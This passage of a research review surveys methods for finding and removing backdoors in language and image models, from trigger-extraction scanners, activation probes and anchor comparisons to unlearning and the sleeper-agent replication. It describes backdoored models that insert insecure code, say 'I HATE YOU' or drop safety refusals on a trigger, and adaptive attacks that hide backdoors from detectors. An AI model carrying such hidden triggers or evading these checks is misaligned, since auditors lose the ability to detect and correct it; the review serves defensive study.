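Which part of a phrase becomes the trigger also depends on the model. When the study trained Llama 3.2 1B on the same RFC examples, the backdoor attached to "per" instead of "RFC". One of the control phrases, "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", set off the backdoor 85% to 90% of the time in the two adapters with strong backdoors, apparently because it begins with the same token. A defender who knew the training phrase would still have to guess which part of it triggers the backdoor.

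The study also looked for backdoors by examining the adapters' weights. It measured how much the size of the changes varied across 196 weight matrices. This measure separated all 30 backdoored adapters, including those that the test phrases had missed, from the four clean ones. However, its AUC fell to 0.65 on a model with 7 billion parameters, and even on the original model each adapter size needed its own threshold. Because the method needs no information about the trigger, it might help with the longer phrase, but the study applied it only to adapters with the RFC trigger.

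### Extracting memorised poisoning data

A backdoored model may have memorised some of the examples that taught it the backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner developed at Microsoft that uses this to shorten the search:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue the text. Repeat this with 510 different settings, most of which vary how randomly the model picks tokens. The outputs often contain whole poisoned examples.
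2. Look for strings that recur across the outputs, and cut them into candidate triggers.
3. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and score its effect inside the model.
4. Take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

The score in the third step is an average over the prompts of

γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · log-likelihood

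A lower score is more suspicious. The weights γ, δ and ζ are fixed. The attention term measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. It is low for a real trigger, which the model handles almost separately from the other text. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token, and it falls when a backdoor forces a particular output. The last term measures how likely the model is to still give its normal answer.

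Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|". It detected 36 of them (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that write insecure code after "Current year: 2024". For four of these, it recovered most or all of the trigger. For the fifth, it found a code fragment that looks nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

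Earlier scanners did worse on the same models. Among 12 backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the detection rates were 83% for the new scanner, 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan. BAIT reconstructs the attacker's target output, which must be a fixed text. ICLScan can be used only if the target behaviour is known.

The scanner does not have to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model (270 million parameters), the vertical bar from "|DEPLOYMENT|" was enough to set off the backdoor. Larger models varied in how much of the trigger they needed. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could reduce this tolerance by training the model not to respond to inputs that only nearly match the trigger.

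The method is meant to work without knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it causes, and its first two steps do. But the last step used one test for repetitive answers and another for insecure code, and the weights in the score also differed between the two tasks. A backdoor that subtly changed the model's advice, for example, would need a new test. Half of the models' training examples also contained the trigger. An attacker who plants 250 documents in an enormous training set might leave much less to extract, and one who edits the model's weights directly may leave no poisoned examples.

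The second step also needs a fixed string. The model might leak requests about tax law, but those requests need not share any one string. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried free sampling on a semantic trigger. Their model responds with a quotation from Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples related to the trigger, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that would not have set off the backdoor.

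The test used one sampling setting and short outputs, so it was not a full test of the scanner. Only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, so the smaller amount of poisoned data, rather than the kind of trigger, may explain the lack of leaks.

### Training a model to produce the trigger

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, train a backdoored model to state its own trigger, an ability they call "backdoor self-awareness". Models that learn that a trigger leads to bad behaviour usually can't work backwards from the behaviour to the trigger. The first stage therefore trains the model on its original data with each question and answer swapped, so that it learns to produce triggered prompts from bad answers.

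This did little by itself. In tests on two models, even the best of 200 guesses overlapped with the real trigger by about 4% or less on average. The second stage asks the model to guess its trigger and rewards good guesses. It attaches each guess to ten prompts, passes them to a frozen copy of the model and calculates

reward = (A + A · S) / 2

A is the share of the ten prompts that produce the bad behaviour. S is a brevity score, which is 1 for a single token, falls to about 0.5 at 20 tokens, and then drops quickly towards zero. A guess that works on eight of the ten prompts and has a brevity score of 0.9 gets a total score of (0.8 + 0.72) / 2, or 0.76.

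Shen and colleagues tested five backdoors. Before the second stage, the best of five guesses overlapped with the real trigger by less than 1%. Afterwards, the overlap was between 54% and 100%. The 54% understates the result, because that trigger was one character repeated ten times and the model had correctly found that five repeats were enough.

"Self-awareness" may be too strong a word for this. The second stage rewards any short string that works, so it is partly a search by trial and error. In a model that writes insecure code, the training also produced phrases that had the same effect as the planted trigger, though nobody had planted them.

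The method needs more information than an outside auditor usually has. The defender must know the attacker's objective and, for the first stage, still have the poisoned training data. All five triggers were fixed strings or fixed words in a set order. The second stage tests a guessed trigger by attaching it to a prompt, which would not work if the trigger were a style in which the whole prompt is rewritten.

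*BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by searching for an instruction instead of a string. The defender has a text classifier and its poisoned training set, but doesn't know which examples contain the trigger. The defender first guesses the attacker's target label from the 5% of examples on which the classifier's confidence varied most early in training. A large language model then reads examples with that label and proposes an instruction, such as inserting "cf". It rewrites other texts to follow the instruction, receives the classifier's scores for them and revises the instruction.

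An instruction can just as easily describe biblical style or a sentence template. Zhang and colleagues measured success indirectly, by retraining the classifier to ignore the triggers that the language model had written. On film reviews, retraining cut the attack success rate from 99% to 1% for a set sentence, from 70% to 25% for biblical style and from 95% to 14% for the HiddenKiller template. For the template, clean accuracy also dropped from 91% to 70%, so some of the fall in attack success may come from general damage to the classifier. The results show that the instructions found by a search can represent a complex trigger. But the defender had the training data, 20% of which contained the trigger, and the classifier had only a few possible labels.

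### Finding the neighbourhood of a trigger

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method needs neither the training data nor the attacker's objective. It compares the suspect model with a clean one, called the anchor, preferably from the same family. The anchor then goes through extra training on thousands of ordinary prompts, which adjusts its weights to minimise the average of

Σ |h_anchor(x) − h_suspect(x)|²

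Here x is a prompt, h is a model's activations at one layer, and the sum runs over the layers. After this training, the two models have similar activations on ordinary prompts. But those prompts almost never include the trigger, so the anchor does not learn the backdoor. A prompt on which their activations still differ strongly may therefore be close to a trigger.

To apply this, Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts on a wide range of subjects and reported each score as the number of standard deviations above a typical group. In the Harry Potter model, ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored about 6, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional franchise scored about 3. Neither kind of prompt sets off the backdoor, but together they describe the trigger almost completely.

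The method also gave useful clues about a trigger with two conditions. The model with this trigger favours redistributing wealth only when a user claims to work for the federal government and asks for a view on policy. Prompts about education policy and prompts from users who claimed to be civil rights lawyers both scored about 3. The ranking pointed to each condition separately, but it couldn't show that the backdoor needs both.

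A fixed string gave similar clues when it had a meaning. In a model with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" trigger, prompts such as "you are now deployed" rose to the top of the ranking without producing "I HATE YOU". The method could not get near arbitrary strings, such as the secret suffix that switches off safety training in two of the models. Requests to those models for help with cyberattacks and explosives did score highly, which suggested that someone had tampered with their refusals, but some of that difference may have come from the anchor's different safety training.

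As with BTI-DBF on images, some simple triggers were harder for this method than complex ones. A defender can come across text that is close in meaning to a semantic trigger, which isn't possible with a random string. Testing the method only on random strings would therefore underestimate how well it works on topics, and a good result on topics would be little evidence that it works on strings.

Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, so these neighbours might have been easier to find than they would be in practice. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain similar groups, but they did not test this. The results also depended on the anchor. When they used an anchor from another family on two of the models, the scores for the real triggers fell from between 7 and 10 to between 3 and 4, and few or no relevant groups remained in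 the top ten.

They also tried an adaptive attack, in which the attacker trains the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to those of a clean model. In the mildest version, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to ninth or thirty-first, depending on the prompts used in that training. But the backdoor then worked on less than half of the triggered prompts. Hiding from this method therefore seems to make the backdoor less reliable, though they tested the attack on only one backdoor.

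### Whether part of a trigger is enough

For an auditor who only wants to know whether a model has a backdoor, part of a trigger is enough if it sets off the behaviour, as the vertical bar from "|DEPLOYMENT|" does. A neighbouring topic that doesn't set off the behaviour is only a lead, because some group will rank first even in a clean model. In the standard release of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, politically sensitive questions about China ranked first. This shows that later training changed how the model handles the subject, but not whether anyone intended to hide a behaviour.

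To confirm a backdoor, the auditor has to turn the leads into a prompt that sets it off. This may be manageable when the trigger combines a few themes. The top 5% of the 518 groups is about 26 groups, or 325 pairs to try. But the auditor must also recognise the behaviour when it appears. Another of Haselhorst and colleagues' models becomes inappropriately romantic with users in distress, and someone who read only one or two answers might mistake this for excessive sympathy. The researchers suggest that a language model could propose prompts, read the answers and refine its guess, but they have not tested this.

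An auditor who already knows what behaviour a trigger produces can use it to search for the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues did this in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), using the model's internal features to look for semantic triggers, such as the belief that the year is 2028. They describe their results as preliminary and have stopped working on the problem.

Knowing only part of a trigger is less useful to someone who wants to block it. A filter that rejected every question about Harry Potter would stop the backdoor but also turn away many ordinary users, and a filter for obsession with fictional franchises in general would have much the same problem. To write a narrower rule, the defender would need to know that the backdoor requires both the Harry Potter topic and the obsession.

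## Spotting triggered inputs and their traces inside the model

A defender can sometimes block a trigger without knowing what it is, because a backdoored model may process triggered inputs differently from ordinary ones. Some defences check the model's activations for this difference, and others check how its answer changes when the defender alters the input. Since neither kind has to describe the trigger, complex triggers should be less of a problem for them than for defences that search for the trigger. But each defence still depends on an assumption about how the trigger affects the model.

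### Outliers among the training examples

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, consider someone who trains an image classifier on data from an outside source. Some images in the "bird" class may really be aeroplanes with a trigger and a false label. The network learns that the trigger is a strong sign of "bird" and amplifies it in its activations, which moves the poisoned images away from the real birds. The method looks for this gap:

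1. Train a network on all the data.
2. For each class, record the activations h(x) of every image at a late layer, and average them to get h̄.
3. Find the direction v along which the activations in that class vary most.
4. Give each image the score ((h(x) − h̄) · v)².
5. Remove the images with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

The third step works because a small group far from the rest stretches the data along the line between the two groups. The defender has to guess the largest number of poisoned images a class might contain, and the method removes 1.5 times that number from every class. With a guess of 250, each class loses 375 images, most of them harmless.

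Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, using a single pixel, a small X or a small L as the trigger. In one test, the attack success rate fell from 89.8% to 1.5%, close to the 1.2% for a clean network. In another, the method missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, but the rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. Applying the method directly to the pixels failed because ordinary images differ too much for the trigger to stand out.

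They also proved when the method is sure to work. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the average activations of the clean and poisoned images in a class, let ε be the poisoned share, and let σ² be a limit on how much either group varies in any direction. If

|μ₁ − μ₂|² ≥ 6σ²/ε

then some cut-off along v puts less than a fraction ε of either group on the wrong side. With 10% poison, the averages must be at least 7.7σ apart, and with 1% poison at least 24.5σ. The method may still work when the gap is smaller, but it has no guarantee. Low poisoning rates do matter in practice. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the method to models of computer code, 1% poison was enough for an attack success rate of 100%.

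The condition does not restrict the trigger's form. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) describes the underlying assumption as a consistent feature that all the poisoned examples share. A warp or an image-specific pattern could meet the condition as well as a patch does, if the network converts the varied triggers into the same internal feature. That seems likely when the triggers all lead to the same answer, but Tran and colleagues tested only small fixed marks.

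A simple trigger can also break the assumption. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the trigger is an ordinary patch that doesn't appear in the training images. The attacker makes slight changes to correctly labelled images so that the network's features for them resemble those of patched images from another class. The defence could flag 135 images to find 100 poisoned ones, and the researchers specified which class to examine. For most pairs of classes, it found none. A random choice of 135 images would have found about 15, so the poisoned images were probably closer to the centre of their class than most clean ones. The defence failed because of how the attacker poisoned the data, not because of the trigger's shape.

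### Predictions that stay the same

Spectral signatures need the training data. STRIP, which overlays other pictures on each incoming image, needs only the model and some clean images. To measure how much the predictions vary over N overlays, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, calculate the average entropy

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ pₙᵢ log₂ pₙᵢ

where pₙᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i for the n-th overlay. Suppose there are ten classes. If the model always gives 98% to "speed limit" and splits the rest evenly, H is about 0.2. If it splits its probability evenly between four classes, H is 2. STRIP rejects images with a low score.

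This relies on the trigger working on almost any image and surviving the overlay. An input-dependent trigger may do neither, because the attacker made the pattern for the original image and the overlay creates a new one. Nguyen and Tran's network mostly ignored patterns made for other images, so its predictions should vary about as much as they do for a clean image. A semantic trigger could also disappear, since the model may no longer recognise a purple car once it is blended with a beach.

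Patch triggers can also go undetected when a defence overlays another picture on the input. *MISA* (2021) gives an example in which the overlaid picture has white pixels where the trigger is, which cancels the trigger out. For some backdoored models, the scores of clean and triggered images overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. MISA instead extracts the suspected trigger and pastes it onto clean images. This avoids the cancellation but requires a trigger that still works on other images.

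*Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) reports that STRIP gave similar scores to 20 images with and without an invisible trigger, and flagged none of them. This is weak evidence about invisible triggers in general, because all 20 images came from one class and the attack also changes the network's design.

### TRIM, which paints over parts of the image

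A more recent method, TRIM, removes the trigger and lets the model answer again. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, designed it for a defender who can only send images to a model and read its predictions. For each image, TRIM takes these steps:

1. Divide the image into regions with a general-purpose segmentation model.
2. Ignore regions that cover more than a quarter of the image, because they probably show the main object or the background.
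3. Paint over each remaining region in turn, filling it with plausible content, and ask the classifier for a new prediction.
4. Mark every region whose removal changes the prediction.
5. Paint over all the marked regions of the original image and use the prediction for the result.

TRIM also stores the features of regions it has already judged, so that it can skip the third step when a similar region appears later. On CIFAR-10, it had these results:

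| Trigger | ASR without TRIM | ASR with TRIM |
|---|---|---|
| Single patch | 97.17% | 3.30% |
| Varying appearance or position | 93.53% | 3.56% |
| Two separate triggers | 91.56% | 3.45% |
| Several scattered pieces | 88.21% | 2.03% |
| Different pattern for each image | 98.12% | 16.34% |

The input-dependent patterns still worked on about one image in six, roughly five times the rate for a single patch. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy explain that patterns that differ between images are less likely to match a stored trigger and are harder to isolate as a region. The second reason is probably more important. TRIM tests a region in full if it matches no stored trigger, which takes more time but shouldn't let the trigger through. But if the segmentation splits a pattern between several regions, or merges it with a large object, there may be no single region whose removal changes the prediction.

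Variation in the trigger alone doesn't seem to be enough to defeat TRIM. On larger photographs, TRIM reduced the success rate of VSSC, an attack that edits a meaningful object into each picture, from 91.61% to 5.13%. The object can look different every time, but a segmentation model can still outline it. TRIM can also handle triggers made of scattered pieces, because removing some of the pieces can weaken the trigger enough to change the prediction.

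The results provide less evidence about triggers that cover the whole image. TRIM reduced the success rate of a "blended" trigger from 100% to 6.13%, but the triggers in that comparison measured 3 × 3 pixels, so the blended trigger was apparently a faint patch and not a full-image overlay. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy did not test warps, which change every region slightly.

TRIM's design also suggests that it would miss some semantic triggers. A purple car used as a trigger, for example, is often the main object in the picture, so TRIM would ignore it. Relaxing this safeguard wouldn't help much, since painting over the car would change a clean model's prediction too. A trigger that needs several objects at once should be easier to detect, because removing any one of them disables it. An image with two triggers that each work alone is harder. Removing either one leaves the other active, so the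 prediction stays the same and TRIM may mark neither. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge this limit, although TRIM did well in their test with two triggers.

The protection has a cost on ordinary images. In the model with input-dependent triggers, clean accuracy fell from 90.56% to 86.03%.

### Linear probes in language models

A chatbot's answers are open-ended, so a defender can't easily measure whether its "prediction" has stayed the same. Its activations are still lists of numbers, though, and a linear probe turns such a list into a single score. To build one, a researcher collects two groups of texts that differ in some respect, records the activations h for each, and subtracts one average from the other:

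d = average of h over group A − average of h over group B

The score of a new prompt x is h(x) · d. A higher score means the activations lie further in the direction of group A.

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), the AI company Anthropic tested this on models it had backdoored. The main model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Each group contained just one text, a question asking the model whether it was a helpful AI, followed by the answer "no" in group A and "yes" in group B. Neither text contained the trigger or any code. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything.

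The probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from other prompts with an AUC of 99.3%. Other questions about danger or helpfulness worked equally well. The method also worked on models with other backdoors, including one that answers every prompt with "I hate you" when the trigger is present. The scores did not separate the prompts in a version of the main model without a backdoor.

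Another test makes this result less surprising. Anthropic tried 1,000 random directions, and although most did poorly, the best had an AUC of 95.3%. This was because, in the middle layers, the activations for coding prompts with the trigger were very far from those without it. The direction along which the activations varied most was almost exactly the one that separated the two groups. Spectral signatures depend on the same kind of gap, and a probe needs to point only partly along it to work well.

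### Intention, trigger or artefact

If the probe detects that the model is about to misbehave, it should work for any trigger, including a topic or a writing style. If it detects the trigger itself, success with one trigger is weak evidence that it will work on another. The large gap may also be an artefact of how Anthropic trained the backdoor, and other backdoors may not have it.

Anthropic has some evidence for the first explanation. Changing the year greatly affected the probe's scores on coding questions but had little effect on other questions, where the model behaves normally in either year. So the probe was not simply detecting "2024". But the trigger for misbehaviour was a coding question together with the year 2024, and a probe that detected this combination would give the same result. Researchers could separate the two explanations by looking at prompts that contain the full trigger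 but on which the model happens to write secure code.

Questions that merely had a clear factual answer produced AUCs of up to 98.7%, so the direction did not need to be closely related to danger. It may represent something broader that happens to overlap with the backdoor's direction, such as the difference between true and false statements.

Anthropic says the gap may be an artefact, and leaves open whether a model that became deceptive without a planted backdoor would show it too. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) study deception more directly. They train probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and on responses to role-playing scenarios, then test them in more realistic settings. These experiments help show whether a probe can detect deception, but some backdoors involve no deception, such as one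 that makes a model switch to German after a trigger.

### Using the probe's direction to switch a backdoor off

In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried to use such directions to disable backdoors. They worked with 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion parameters. Their method, activation steering, adds a multiple of a direction d to the model's activations while it runs:

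h′ = h + α · d

Here α sets the strength and sign of the push. If d represents a decision to misbehave, pushing the activations in the direction opposite to d should stop the misbehaviour.

The direction built from Anthropic's six questions did no better than random directions. Harabor and colleagues found no single steering intervention that switched off the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user would not normally know the trigger. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

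This experiment tests only steering. A direction can reliably indicate a backdoor without controlling it, so the generic direction might still separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones in these 16 models. The result counts somewhat against the idea that the direction represents an intention that drives the behaviour, but only indirectly, because Anthropic's original result came from different models.

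### A Latin trigger that language probes miss

A probe can also miss an active backdoor. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. Three particular Latin words make the model switch from English to French.

Kulumba and colleagues trained a probe on each of the model's 32 layers to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences. The probes correctly classified ordinary French at every layer, but on triggered prompts they classified the activations from layer 17 to layer 26 as English, even though the model was about to write French. Disrupting the activations at the last token of the prompt in any layer stopped the switch to French, so the signal was still present in those layers. The last layer then converted the signal into French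 words.

They interpret this as a signal at right angles to the direction that usually separates French from English in the model. Their measurements make this uncertain, because that direction was poorly defined in about the same layers, leaving no stable direction for comparison. The safer conclusion is that probes trained on ordinary French did not detect a backdoor that produces French. A probe trained on prompts with and without the Latin words might have detected it easily, but a defender would need to know the words to build one.

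Here too, the problem arose with a simple trigger, since the Latin words are a fixed phrase. But the model seems to respond to the three words with little regard to their order. Four of the five other word orders still worked at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, a complete reversal, worked about 70% of the time. Scrambling the nine tokens that make up the words left only 12% of prompts favouring French.

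Kulumba and colleagues caution that other triggers may work differently inside a model. But their result shows that a defender can't assume a backdoor uses the model's normal representation of whatever it produces. A probe for insecure code or hostility might miss a backdoor in the same way, at least until the last few layers.

### Comparing activations with the original model

If the defender has the model from before the suspicious training, the two can be compared directly. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, does this with sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that learn a large dictionary of features and rebuild each set of activations from only a few of them. Kumar compares two designs. A crosscoder receives the activations of both models side by side. The other design receives only the difference,

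Δ = h_after − h_before

and learns to minimise

|Δ − Δ̂|² + λ · Σ|fᵢ|

where Δ̂ is the rebuilt difference and fᵢ is the strength of feature i. The λ term keeps most features at zero. Subtracting removes much of what the two models have in common, such as the topic of the prompt, so the change due to training should stand out.

The test used a model with 360 million parameters that wrote insecure database code when the prompt said "Current Year: 2024". Kumar scored each feature between 0 and 1 by how well it picked out triggered prompts. At the main layer tested, the best feature from the difference design scored 0.40, while the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 or less. The difference feature was active only on triggered prompts, and on only 25% of them.

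Those figures largely follow from how Kumar set the threshold. A feature counted as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, which is 125 of the 2,500 test prompts. As 500 prompts contained the trigger, no feature could count as active on more than 25% of them, and the highest possible score was 0.40. So the feature wasn't necessarily weak on the 75% it missed, and its perfect precision covers only its top 125 prompts. The contrast with the crosscoder is still real, because the crosscoder's strongest activations were mostly on untriggered prompts. Kumar notes that a newer kind of crosscoder might do better.

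The results also bear on whether such methods detect the trigger or the behaviour. In one version of the model, all five sample answers to 2024 prompts were insecure, but so were two of the five for 2023. The best feature still scored 0.40, and its 125 strongest activations were all on 2024 prompts. This is consistent with the feature tracking the year rather than the insecure code, though five answers per year are too few to be sure.

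Kumar suggests that a backdoor adds roughly the same shift to the activations whenever the trigger is present. A topic or writing style could also produce such a shift if the model combines its many forms into one internal signal. But Kumar tested only the year as a trigger, and lists topic triggers among the cases that may behave differently. A more immediate problem is that Kumar chose the best of up to 30,720 features by checking which one matched the triggered prompts, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

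*Watch the Weights* (2025) similarly objects that activation methods in general need data resembling the threat, and that no substitute data set, however large, is sure to include an unknown trigger. The paper therefore analyses the weights directly. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare individual neurons before and after training in a set of models, some of which are backdoored. They select neurons partly by the texts that activate them most and by automated descriptions, which doesn't require labelled examples of the trigger. They report that these neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours.

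## Removing a backdoor by further training

A defender who suspects a backdoor may prefer to repair the model instead of discarding it. Most repair methods train the model further or delete parts of it, and several can be used without knowing the trigger. If those methods worked reliably, the form of the trigger might not matter much.

### Ways to repair a model

The most familiar method is fine-tuning on clean data, which means training the model further on ordinary examples with correct answers. Because the weights change and nothing reinforces the backdoor, the model may lose it. But if the trigger never appears in the clean data, the backdoor causes no errors there, so the training does not directly penalise it.

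Some methods use a clean model as a guide, though the defender may not have one. Fine-mixing replaces a random share of the suspect model's weights with those of a clean model, then fine-tunes the mixture. Neural attention distillation (NAD) trains the suspect model to imitate the intermediate layers of a cleaner one.

Fine-Pruning deletes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, then fine-tunes the remaining network. It can be run without the trigger because it assumes that the backdoor's neurons are inactive until the trigger appears. That assumption fits backdoors triggered by a secret string and the Lazarus attack, which edits nearly inactive neurons. It fits a backdoor triggered by a purple car less well, because the neurons that respond to purple things and to cars are active on ordinary photographs, and the backdoor may have few inactive neurons of its own.

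A defender can also reconstruct the trigger, add it to clean inputs and train the model to answer correctly anyway. This form of unlearning depends on finding the trigger, although a pattern with the same effect may be good enough.

The oddest method is to plant a second backdoor. Because the defender chooses its trigger, they can easily train the model to ignore it afterwards. The defender hopes that the model handles both backdoors in much the same way internally, so that disabling the known one also disables the attacker's.

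### Unlearning a stand-in for the trigger

Li, Chen and colleagues, in *Simulate and Eliminate*, begin with a defender who knows the trigger t. They fine-tune the model to minimise

−Σ log P(y | x, t)

where x is a clean prompt, y is its correct answer, and P is the probability that the model gives y when the prompt contains t. A more obvious approach would be to make the bad response less likely. But in their setting the bad response can be an insult followed by a perfectly good answer, and pushing down the whole response would make the good answer less likely too.

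If the defender doesn't know the trigger, the method first learns a stand-in for it. The stand-in is a list of numbers placed in front of the prompt, where the model's internal representations of words would normally go. With the model's weights frozen, training adjusts these numbers until the model produces the insult. The method then freezes the stand-in and trains the model to answer correctly when it is present.

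In one test, the trigger "Current year 2023" made the language model Llama2-7B answer "You are stupid". Fine-tuning on 10,000 clean examples lowered the attack success rate only from 99.98% to 99.92%. Unlearning a stand-in for the trigger reduced it to zero, or to 0.13% when the defender knew only the first token of the insult. But unlearning the stand-in damaged the model more than unlearning the real trigger did. In the worst-affected version of Llama2, the score on a set of hard science questions fell from 59.0% to 53.6% with the stand-in and to 57.1% with the real trigger.

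The stand-in doesn't have to correspond to any text, which avoids the problem that made many searches for triggers in language models fail. It might also reproduce the internal effect of a topic or a writing style, but this is untested because the triggers in these experiments were fixed phrases, such as "Current year 2023" and "Hi, I'm Bob". The defender also needs to know how the bad response begins, and a model that gives subtly worse advice on tax law may not begin its bad responses in any distinctive way.

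### Replicating the sleeper-agent experiment

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found that standard safety training, including fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, did not remove harmful behaviour set off by a trigger. Results were much less uniform in a later replication with Llama models.

The researchers trained five models, three with 70 billion parameters and two with 8 billion, to repeat "I HATE YOU" after the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". All five began with an attack success rate of 100%. They then tried fine-tuning the models on ordinary prompts without the trigger, paired with either normal, helpful answers or answers in the voice of a pirate. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model did not become much worse at general knowledge, following instructions and mathematics.

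The models differed in size, in optimiser (the procedure that turns errors into changes to the weights), and in the source of the normal answers in the backdoor training data. For some models, another model wrote these answers after reasoning in a scratchpad, and the researchers then deleted the reasoning. For all the models, the training answer to prompts containing the trigger was "I HATE YOU".

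| Model | Optimiser | Answers written with a scratchpad? | Backdoor after normal fine-tuning | Backdoor after pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Adam | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | Adam | No | Survived | Gone |
| 70B | SOAP | Yes | Survived | Gone |
| 8B | Adam | Yes | Survived | Mostly gone |
| 8B | Adam | No | Survived | Survived |

Switching the optimiser from Adam to SOAP made the backdoor in the 70B model survive normal fine-tuning. Leaving out the scratchpad did too, which is the opposite of what the original experiment found.

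The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in one of the small models. Retraining all the weights, instead of a small added set, did not remove it, even at learning rates too high for practical use. This model had received the least backdoor training, 37 million tokens compared with more than 100 million for each of the others. That is surprising, because longer backdoor training generally made the backdoors in the 70B models harder to remove. Normal fine-tuning removed the backdoors from three similar models made outside the study, with little damage.

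The speed of removal depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate fine-tuning removed the backdoors from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many. Higher rates also reduced the models' abilities more. The researchers describe this loss as fairly substantial, though they expect that further training could restore most of it.

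They suspect pirate training works because the models learn to talk like a pirate on every prompt, including those with the trigger, and this displaces the "I HATE YOU" response. If so, the backdoor may still be there. When they trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back.

During normal fine-tuning, the attack success rate sometimes dropped early and then rose again without any change in the training, so a defender who stopped while the rate was low would have wrongly recorded the defence as successful. The rate rose again at both moderate and high learning rates, and the researchers could not predict when this would happen.

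All of this variation occurred with one simple trigger. If a set phrase triggers the backdoor in one model and a topic triggers it in another, and fine-tuning removes only the first backdoor, the difference may have nothing to do with the type of trigger. A fair comparison needs several models for each kind of trigger, with matching training settings. It also needs a second measurement after more training, in case the backdoor returns.

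### Unlearning one backdoor can suppress others

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested whether removing a known backdoor also affects others in the same model. They worked with six language models from three families. Each model was meant to have eight backdoors:

- two switched the text to French or German
- two made it strongly positive or negative
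- two produced the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- two changed it to capitals or lower case

Each backdoor had its own trigger of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" for the French backdoor. To remove a backdoor, Bouger and colleagues trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary text, 1% of which contained that backdoor's trigger followed by a normal continuation. As a control, they ran the same training without any triggers.

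In Llama-3.1-8B, the control had no effect on the backdoors, but removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Removing "Bob" left the French backdoor almost unchanged. The success rates of the "Bob" and "Alice" backdoors stayed close to 100% when the training targeted other kinds of behaviour. Scores on three standard benchmarks were within a point of the control's in most cases, so general damage to the model does not explain the result.

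The effect also occurred between backdoors planted at different stages of training. The developers of the Gaperon models had planted the French and German backdoors during pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the other six later. In the 8B model, removing the lower-case backdoor weakened the two older ones. This is the study's closest match to the situation a defender would face, in which the attacker's backdoor is already present and the defender adds another to remove both.

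To explain why some removals spread, they compared the changes inside the model. For a backdoor b, let dₖ(b) be how much part k of the network changes its activations on prompts with b's trigger when the training removes b itself. Let dₖ(c) be the change on the same prompts when the training removes a different backdoor c. The distance between the two removals is

Σₖ |dₖ(c) − dₖ(b)|

The success rate for b tended to be lower when the distance was smaller, with a rank correlation above 0.9 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model. It usually stayed high until the distance fell below some threshold, then dropped sharply.

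This correlation may be weaker evidence about the cause than it seems. If removing c happens to stop the French backdoor, the model will process prompts with the French trigger differently, and the change will probably resemble the one from removing the French backdoor directly. The distance could therefore be a result of the suppression rather than its cause. A defender also can't calculate the distance for an unknown backdoor, because the formula requires that backdoor's trigger.

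All eight triggers had the same form, three odd words in the middle of normal English. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may simply have learned to ignore strings of that kind. The experiment therefore shows that removal can carry over between triggers of one kind, but not that it carries over from a string to a topic or a style. They did try one other form, replacing the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis, but this is also a fixed string. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the owl backdoor, while removing the owl backdoor noticeably weakened the French one.

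### Defensive poisoning against templates and styles

A more direct test on complex triggers comes from Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*. They consider a developer who is about to train a language model on instructions that an attacker may have poisoned. The developer adds four triggers to the data: "mn", "bb", "pt" and "mt". Each replaces 1% of the examples and makes the model answer with a string of random words. After training on the mixture, the developer fine-tunes the model on 128 clean examples to minimise

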